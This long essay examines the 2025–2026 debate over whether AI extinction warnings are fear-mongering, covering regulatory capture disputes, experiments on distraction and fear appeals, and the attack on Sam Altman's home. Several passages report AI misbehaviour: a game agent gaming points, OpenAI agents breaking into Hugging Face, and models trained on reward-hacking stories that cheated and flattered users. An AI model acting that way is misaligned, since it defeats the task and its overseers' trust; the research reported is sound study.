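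In his long essay of 23 November, Pinker criticized Alexander's forecast of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity, pointing out that this was higher than the odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary in the novelist's voice, singled out "moods with decimal points", Pinker's phrase for such estimates.

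The phrase is a four-word debunking argument that attributes the estimate to a mood, with nothing to connect that mood to the truth. It has some force against the exact figure, since no calculation produces 25% rather than 15%. It has little force against the view that the chance is substantial, because Alexander has given reasons for that view. It would work equally well against anyone who says the chance is practically zero, since no calculation produces that number either.

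The philosopher Dan Williams, who calls for "responsible AI scepticism", thinks sceptics can't win by discrediting the believers. On 22 November, Williams (2026) wrote in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many well-informed people take the expectation of imminent superintelligence seriously, including AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records, though it would be nice to dismiss it as the ramblings of charlatans. This doesn't make them right, but it does make it harder to believe that their view rests only on a mood.

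By the end of November the quarrel had mostly returned to AI. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) lists the questions for an interview with Pinker: whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the estimates of extinction come from. Robbins noticed that the two men already agreed that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

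## The charge of fear-mongering and the replies to it

Steven Pinker treats people who fear AI as muddled, not dishonest, when he mocks "moods with decimal points". Other critics accuse them of fear-mongering, which means spreading fear that the speaker knows or should know is exaggerated, usually for gain.

Suppose a man who sells burglar alarms tells everyone on a street that there have been ten break-ins there this year. If he knows there were only two, he is fear-mongering. He is also fear-mongering if he heard "about ten" in a pub and never checked, because someone in his trade should have. If the police gave him the wrong figure, he is merely mistaken. If there really were ten, he is giving a useful warning, even though it sells just as many alarms.

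To support a charge of fear-mongering, a critic must show more than that somebody profits from a warning. The danger must also be smaller than the speaker says, and the speaker must know that or be careless about it. Whether people overstate the risk of extinction is the central question in the debate about AI, but their private beliefs are easier to investigate. People who exaggerate for effect should be calmer in private than in public, and should have been calmer before they had anything to gain. Jacob Coxon described the opposite at OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that senior people there toned down their fears for the press.

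### Extinction as a sales pitch

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes a mild version of the charge. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio argues that investors will pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and that nothing makes AI sound more powerful than the claim that it could kill everyone. If it can wipe out civilisation, it can surely also do routine office work such as answering email.

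Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", and accepts that the risks can be real. He is describing an effect that even an accurate warning given in good faith could have, so strictly speaking he isn't accusing anybody of fear-mongering.

It's unclear whether warnings about AI help companies attract investment or customers. Investment in AI soared after the warnings of 2023, but ChatGPT had also just become very popular. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that faster development then made people more worried. Serazio's own research also seems to count against the theory. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The ads promote using AI to organise book clubs and write children's fan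 letters. If companies thought that warnings of extinction sold subscriptions, they would presumably include them in their ads.

Commercials are aimed at customers, though, and the warnings might persuade investors instead. At least one investor, Gavin Baker, thinks they do harm. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Baker complained on the All-In podcast in August 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was turning the public against AI. Baker worried that this hostility was making business difficult for AI companies. Amodei replied that the public's distrust did not come mainly from warnings. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises, such as curing cancer. A warning could still raise one company's value while hurting the industry as a whole, but nobody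 seems to have measured whether this happens.

### The quarrel over Jack Clark's speech

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, Andrew Ng, the co-founder of Google's AI lab, accused companies training large models of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve themselves. He wrote that they had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who release their models openly. He added that frightening claims are an easy way to get attention, let companies and legislators present themselves as saviours, and create customers for businesses that help others comply with new rules.

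Ng also described how someone could slide into exaggeration without planning to. A person makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, gets attention and praise, and says something stronger. After a few rounds, the person feels bound to stay consistent with their earlier statements. This is more believable than a plot because nobody has to lie, but Ng named no examples, so it's hard to check how often this happens. His view had not softened by September 2026, when he called the extinction warnings science fiction and a PR wave meant to shape regulation. Constantin (2026) noted that Ng had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023 (*Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

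The best-known quarrel over regulatory capture began with a speech by Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic. He gave it at a conference in Berkeley and published the text, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), in his newsletter on 13 October 2025. Clark recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom. When he turned on the light, he saw a pile of clothes, a bookshelf or a lampshade. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature", while others spend large sums to persuade them that it is a pile of clothes.

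Clark's argument resembles Meredith Whittaker's ghost story, except that he thinks the ghost is real, and he gave some reasons for thinking so. In 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI, they described an AI playing a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles, hitting walls and catching fire, because it could keep collecting points that way. Clark also said that AI was beginning to write parts of the software used to build its successors, and that Anthropic's newest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool.

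These observations are fair, but the image goes beyond them. A boat that chases points has a badly chosen goal, whereas a creature in a dark bedroom wants to hurt the child. Clark wrote in a preamble that his argument didn't depend on whether AI was really self-aware or only acting that way, but in the speech he was "sure it is coming to life". He told the audience that anyone who believed the creature wasn't real was guaranteed to lose, which makes doubt a mistake before anyone has examined the reasons for it.

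Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He was urging people to prepare for a crisis, not to cause one, but a critic could easily cite the remark as evidence that fear-mongering is a strategy.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied on X. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

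Sacks seems to have meant California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor had signed at the end of September. The law makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said the company had backed a state law only because the federal government was slow, and that simple rules with thresholds would protect startups. He argued that AI should have labels, as food, medicine and aircraft do. He hoped openness now would spare AI restrictive rules like those the nuclear industry got.

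Clark had given a speech about fear. When Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering, Clark replied with an argument about labels and did not defend his description of AI as a creature.

Others joined in, several of them with a stake in the outcome. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, describes the exchange. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to sneak in laws for the whole country through California. Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks then accused Hoffman of funding "dirty tricks" against President Trump, and Elon Musk, who ran a rival AI company, endorsed Sacks.

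Amodei (2025) replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that the Californian law exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

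The exemption convincingly answers the claim that this law crushes startups, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for Anthropic over mid-sized rivals. If complying cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just over the threshold, but about 0.07% for Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. Anthropic also already published a safety policy, so it had less to do to comply than a company that didn't.

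Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its details. Sacks answered that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and that companies would wait for approval of their models while China raced ahead. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, arguing that big restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with San Francisco's rules than small restaurants do, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Regulated markets can clearly stay competitive, but AI is harder to enter than the restaurant business because it can require billions of dollars' worth of chips.

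### Whether talk of doom crowds out present harms

Some critics want more regulation of AI and think that talk of extinction gets in the way. Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI was already causing harm, and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. He didn't accuse Coxon of lying, and he defended him against false claims about his career and against a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* was harsher. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper responding to the editorial, quotes its line "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and its call for discussion of "actual risks".

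A true warning can distract people just as a false one can, so distraction is not evidence of fear-mongering, though it would still be a real drawback.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* divides one version of the distraction argument into two steps, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that this hype and investment then draw attention away from the harms AI causes today. The paper questions both steps, and also points out that AI companies show strong concern about immediate harms in their communications, since those harms can damage their brands.

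Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people who read about extinction care less about other problems. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in topic.

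The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms. The researchers adjusted their results because they had planned to test 69 hypotheses, and a few would probably look like real effects by chance.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
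|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 (not reliable) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May, not reliable) | +0.07 (not reliable) |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (May, borderline) | +0.11 (not reliable) |

The only hint of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in May, which did not reappear in the larger June experiment. If anything, reading about extinction made some people slightly more worried about every kind of harm. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

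But reading five headlines in a survey is very little exposure compared with months of news. Survey respondents can also give every risk a nine, while a parliament has to divide limited time among risks and a charity has to divide limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals, but not against the claim that it distracts institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Researchers could test this by comparing what governments funded and passed before and after they took up the subject of extinction.

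### A paid campaign on both sides

After Coxon's thread in September 2026, dozens of accounts on X described the warnings about AI as a paid influence campaign. They disagreed about who had paid for it. Some said it promoted a left-wing or globalist agenda, and others said it protected OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members focus on AI. Around the same time, President Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

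The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI do pay popular creators to make videos about AI, and Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, accepts that many well-funded groups are spreading the message. But paying to publicize a danger doesn't make it less real, just as a charity's advertisements about seat belts don't make car crashes less deadly. Critics who treat the funding as evidence of fear-mongering would have to show that the funders don't believe the message or haven't bothered to check it.

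Johnston replied that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He used AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising the evaluator METR. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm a16z or industry-backed political groups such as Leading The Future.

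The accounts' ties to the industry matter more than the timing of their posts, because thousands of people post about the same news on the same day without arranging it. Sceptics had similarly pointed to how quickly Coxon's thread was picked up, which didn't prove much either. Johnston also found the accounts by searching for the attacks, so the analysis can't show what proportion of all critics have links to the industry. Some of the most frequent posters had no known links, and a few were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype.

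If Johnston is right, both sides have paid advocates. That is a useful reply to anyone who cites funding as proof that the fear is baseless, since the same objection applies to their own side. But it is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

### Warnings older than the companies

People who warn about AI can also answer the charge by denying the motive, arguing that fear is appropriate, or distancing themselves from those who use sensational language.

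Alexander rejects the idea that AI companies issue warnings for hype, distraction or regulatory capture, calling all three explanations "clearly false". He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which most researchers gave at least a 10% chance of such a catastrophe and 72% wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority.

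Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey's 2023 round framed the question to which half of respondents had answered 5% or more. The answers in that round did depend on the exact question, with the share of researchers who gave at least 10% ranging from 38% to 51%. Katja Grace, who has led every round, answered the main objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

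Newer surveys also find that experts are worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years under business as usual. But the study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a bad cyberattack could cause that without killing anyone. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

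Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe, while LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had only just left Google. That may make him a better example, since he gave up a job to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* team risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left.

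Alexander's second argument is that the executives were worried about AI long before they had companies. Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he didn't work in tech and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. The record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety as their number grew. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money and win.

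Unlike the salesman, Amodei warned of the danger before he had anything to sell, so it's very unlikely that he invented it to help Anthropic. But he could still have come to overstate it. Ng describes people who grow more alarmist as they are rewarded, and this can happen even to someone whose first warning was sincere.

Denying the motive is a strong reply to the claim that companies made up the danger to keep out competitors. Alexander adds that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and Baker's complaint about lost business gives him some support. The denial hardly affects Serazio's and Marcus's arguments, because warnings could attract investors or distract governments even if nobody meant them to.

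### Appropriate fear and sober language

Clark's speech offers a different defence, that fear is the right response to something dangerous. A hiker who is afraid of a bear on the path isn't panicking. This defence answers the charge of exaggeration more directly than the other replies, but it is also the hardest to support, because it requires showing that AI is in fact dangerous.

Later events somewhat support Clark's case. In October 2025 he relied on the example of a boat in a video game. The following July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. According to Kahn, some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August while it tightened its controls. AI companies don't usually stop their most important work for publicity, although OpenAI also had an embarrassing incident to answer for. The pause suggests that people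 there really were afraid of losing control of their systems, though it doesn't show that they feared extinction.

Amodei took the third approach in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he advised readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and calling for extreme actions without enough evidence. He thought it was clear even then that a backlash would follow. He didn't name any of these voices, so readers can't judge whether the description is fair.

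Amodei's essay differs from fear-mongering in substance as well as tone, because it makes points that someone trying to spread as much fear as possible would have no reason to make. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make powerful AIs seek power, because he thinks its proponents mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. He says his concerns could turn out to be moot, for instance if AI improves more slowly than he expects. He also wants limited rules for now, with stricter ones only if stronger evidence appears.

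Yet he also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023, and he imagined a security official describing powerful AI as perhaps the most serious threat to national security ever. He objects to the language of science fiction but uses a fair amount of it himself. The essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, and the section on AIs that turn against people has the heading "I'm sorry, Dave", a line from the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Clark had published his speech about the creature only three months earlier. Critics can reasonably ask Anthropic's leaders to follow their own advice, but a frightening metaphor doesn't make the underlying estimate wrong.

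### Sincere and self-interested

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, watched the quarrel with Sacks and concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) based this personal judgment on years of experience with corporate spin. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety who is far more worried about AI than Sacks is. Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned but called the company hypocritical, since it benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on. Unlike Sacks, who thinks Anthropic makes AI sound too dangerous, Shapira thinks it makes the danger look too manageable. If even Anthropic builds AI, Shapira said, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

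Ball suggests that the technology giants cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and did it so successfully that their leaders now seem to believe it. If so, these leaders aren't lying when they say AI could kill everyone, though they could still be careless if they never question a belief that flatters them.

Sincerity is hardest to tell from self-interest when both lead to the same decision. Anthropic's leaders argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful companies should be among those building it. Doing so requires them to raise billions of dollars and sell excellent products, which they would also do if they cared only about money. Amodei also wants to keep American chips out of Chinese data centres. This policy may well be prudent, but it would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

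Decisions that cost the company money are more revealing. Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by restricting sales to companies under Chinese control. Amodei also warns about dangers that reflect badly on his own business. His January essay discusses how a rogue company could use AI to seize power, and in August he said that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power. If he wanted only to frighten people into helping Anthropic, he would probably leave these warnings out.

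His call in September for the industry to pace itself is harder to interpret, because someone who sincerely feared extinction could make the same proposal as someone who wanted to protect a lead. Anthropic had a lot to lose from slowing down, since its annual revenue rate had grown from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August. But if every company slowed down together, those near the front would keep their places, and those trying to catch up would suffer most.

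In his letter, Ng listed incentives for fear-mongering but admitted that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he said he usually argues about what a policy would do instead. That is sensible advice, but he didn't follow it in September 2026, when he called the warnings a PR wave.

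## What frightening messages do to their audiences

A sincere and accurate warning can still have bad effects. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone might write to a politician, lie awake worrying or stop listening. The most common reaction matters even to people who are certain the warning is true.

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing a threat to them. Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns, so they know much more about fear appeals used to promote vaccination than about those concerning AI.

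### When fear leads to action

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, an influential account of how people respond to frightening messages. Suppose a family gets a letter saying that there is lead in their tap water. According to the model, they first judge the threat by asking how harmful lead is and whether they are drinking it. If either answer reassures them, they throw the letter away. If neither does, they become afraid and ask whether anything removes the lead and whether they could manage it themselves.

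Suppose a water company sends households a letter warning them about their tap water. If the letter says that a cheap filter will work, they will probably buy one. Witte calls this danger control. If the letter offers no remedy, or one they can't afford, they have to deal with their fear instead. They may stop reading, decide that the company is exaggerating or joke about the warning. Witte calls this fear control. According to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories meant to discourage heavy drinking, Witte's theory is one of the most widely applied theories of how fear appeals work.

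The model is discouraging for people who warn about extinction. No threat is more severe, but a nurse who reads about it can't make a neural network safe and may doubt that signing a petition would help. Witte's model predicts that many people in the nurse's position will avoid the subject or mock it. (That doesn't mean everyone who mocks it is secretly afraid. Some people just find the idea silly.)

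The largest test of such theories is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none, and measured how closely each group's attitudes, intentions and behaviour matched the message's advice. The average difference was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a typical person in the frightened group followed the advice more closely than about 61% of the comparison group.

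The effect of a frightening message depended on its content. An "efficacy statement" is a claim that people can do what the message recommends, or that doing it will work.

| Type of message | Average effect (standard deviations) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends something people do once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends something they must keep doing | 0.21 | 166 |

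These results only partly support Witte's model. Messages worked about twice as well when they told people what they could do about the threat, but those that didn't still had a small positive effect, although the model, read strictly, predicts that they would backfire. Tannenbaum's team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. However, the two kinds of message were tested in different studies, so other differences between those studies may explain some of the gap.

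Messages that stressed how severe a danger was, without stressing the audience's own risk, changed attitudes and intentions but did not reliably change behaviour. In 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, highly frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones. If that holds for AI, saying "everyone will die" may persuade no more people than saying "this could go badly wrong", although the first will probably get more clicks.

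The evidence is limited. Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health, and about four-fifths measured the outcome on the same day. The 27 samples measured more than two weeks later showed effects at least as large, which is mildly reassuring, but they came from different studies of different messages.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which critics such as Gerjo Kok argue that fear makes people defensive and changes their behaviour only in very rare cases. Their case is strongest where researchers have measured behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that a frightening flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

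### Sharing a warning and acting on it

Climate change resembles AI more than tetanus does, since one person alone can do little about either. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging people to care about climate change, on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a gloomy message designed to provoke negative emotions. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

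Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. As a final measure, they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, searching for particular combinations of digits. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

The gloomy message increased sharing by 12.1%, the most of the eleven approaches, and it worked even on people who generally didn't believe in climate change. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. This may be partly because participants ran out of patience, since the approaches that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, some approaches still had a negative effect.

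The message also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. This conflicts with Tannenbaum's conclusion that fear appeals don't backfire, perhaps because a carbon tax, unlike a dental check-up, provokes political loyalties. AI regulation could easily provoke them too, now that the White House has called fears of AI a hoax.

The tree task gives advocates reason to be cautious about their own statistics. Jacob Coxon's thread spread very widely, but a repost takes only a second. If the climate result carries over to AI, alarming messages are very effective at prompting reposts but poor at prompting anything that takes effort.

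### What researchers have measured for AI

The evidence on frightening messages about AI is limited. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction are probably the best. In them, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. This shows that such messages can shift beliefs at least for the length of a survey, but not whether the shift lasts or whether anyone acts on it.

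In surveys in 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, asked people to name events that could cause human extinction within a century, then showed them an article or video about AI and asked again. More people named AI the second time. This is hard to interpret, because an article or video about any risk would presumably bring that risk to mind.

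Long exposure to the arguments may change minds less than a headline does. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them experienced forecasters, for eight weeks of reading and debate. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The participants already had firm views, so the result is weak evidence about people who have never thought about the subject. But it suggests that frightening arguments don't persuade everyone, even when they are made carefully and at length.

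Researchers could run a better experiment fairly cheaply. They could give one group a warning about AI, a second the same warning with one specific thing to do, and a third a hopeful account of what AI could achieve, then check a month later who had contacted a politician and who was sleeping badly. Advocates have good reason to want this test, because guesses about persuasion are often wrong. Environmental agencies have promoted carbon footprint calculators for years, but *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared this kind of feedback with other approaches and found that it failed to change people's behaviour.

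### Anxiety and hopelessness

Tannenbaum's team found that fear appeals raised fear by a full standard deviation in the 71 samples where researchers asked about it. That is more than three times their average effect on attitudes and actions, so a campaign that persuades a few people may scare many more. But the researchers in those studies were checking whether the message had worked as intended, so they asked how afraid people were at the time and didn't look for lasting anxiety.

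Most of the evidence of lasting distress about AI consists of personal accounts, such as the messages Kat Tenbarge received from anxious followers after Coxon's thread. Nobody seems to have checked how long such distress lasts.

Surveys about climate change give some idea of how frightening messages might affect people. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. In it, 59% said they were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives. Even for climate change, the effect of the messages is hard to separate from the effect of the climate itself, because people whose town has flooded can worry about floods without hearing a campaign.

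Better information about the odds may not calm people much. In a 2001 study, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a short, painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 if it was 99%. When the threat was losing $20 instead, the answers were $1 and $18. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "probability neglect." When an outcome is vivid enough, people react to it and largely ignore how likely it is. Someone who lowers their p(doom) from 20% to 2% has good reason to feel much better, but may feel almost as frightened as before.

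A person who worries about a real danger and acts on it may be better off than one who is calm and unprepared, so fear isn't always harmful. The clearest harm is to people who are very frightened and can do nothing useful about the danger, which is the situation Witte's model describes.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, setting an exterior gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas later that morning at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

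A Texas man facing federal charges related to an attack on an AI company was carrying a document about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) adds that the document was titled "Your Last Warning", called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses.

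The man faces federal charges and state charges that include attempted murder. Newsday reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty to the state charges. His lawyer says that he was suffering from acute psychosis and that prosecutors have oversimplified the case. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

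Within two days, people were arguing about who was to blame. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Some people replied that AI executives often give similar warnings (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman, for example, signed the extinction statement in 2023. After the attack, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked for calmer rhetoric.

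Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the more careful argument, in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to be violent. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, condemned the attack. It said the suspect had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as "ambiguous".

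If the document is genuine, talk of extinction probably influenced his choice of target. It is much harder to say whether he would have attacked someone else without it. The defence's account doesn't rule out Weiss-Blatt's. People in a psychotic state often build delusions out of whatever those around them are discussing, so illness could explain why he acted while fear of AI explains why he went to Altman's house.

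One attack can't show how dangerous the rhetoric is in general. If about half of American adults think AI is likely to destroy humanity, as the poll of October 2025 suggests, that is roughly 140 million people. Almost none of them have attacked anybody, so the belief plainly doesn't lead to violence by itself. But with an audience that large, even an extremely rare reaction will sometimes occur. (Two days after the fire, police arrested two more people over a gunshot near Altman's property. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*, writes that it was unclear whether Altman was the target.)

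In Witte's model, people act on fear when they believe that some action will work, even if the action is illegal or the belief is false. Someone convinced that everyone is about to die and that petitions are useless may conclude that violence is the only option left. Groups that warn about AI therefore have a practical reason to explain what peaceful action could achieve, and to say plainly that violence is wrong and would not stop AI.

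### Stories of hostile AI as training data

Some researchers worry that frightening messages about AI also affect AI systems themselves. Language models learn from text that includes decades of fiction about murderous computers and thousands of forum posts about how an AI might deceive its makers. Developers then train the model to act as an AI assistant. If most of what the model has learned about AIs is that they betray people, it might do the same, and the warnings would have helped cause the behavior they describe.

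Researchers at Anthropic tested a narrow version of this in January 2025. They trained models on invented documents about Claude's supposed tendency to "reward hack", meaning to earn a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The documents contained no examples of how to cheat, but the models still became more likely to cheat and to behave in related ways, such as flattering users. Further ordinary training removed the worst of this behaviour, but not all of it.

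In *Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about AIs behaving badly or well. Extra documents about badly behaved AIs made the models choose harmful actions more often in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a larger effect, reducing the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

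Unlike most claims about the harm that warnings do, this worry has experimental support. But the evidence falls far short of showing that essays about extinction have made any commercial model dangerous. The models were small by current standards, the researchers deliberately added the documents in large numbers, and asking a model about a hypothetical situation is a poor substitute for observing it work as an agent.

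The results also suggest a remedy. Developers choose their models' training data, so they can leave out some of the frightening material and add accounts of AIs that behave well. That would be much easier than persuading writers to stop describing dangerous AIs.

This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI warnings are only ghost stories. If a few thousand documents can make a model behave badly, its good behaviour is fragile, which is one of the worries behind the warnings.

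### Whether to offer hope

People who want the public to take AI risk seriously disagree about whether to offer hope too. Those in favour point out that films, novels and news stories about AI are already mostly grim. They want advocates to describe what the world would gain if AI went well, such as earlier diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease or a personal tutor for every child. They fear that people will otherwise ignore the subject or demand crude bans. Dario Amodei, whose company would sell the technology in that hopeful future, made a similar case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, arguing that fear is one motive for action but people also need hope.

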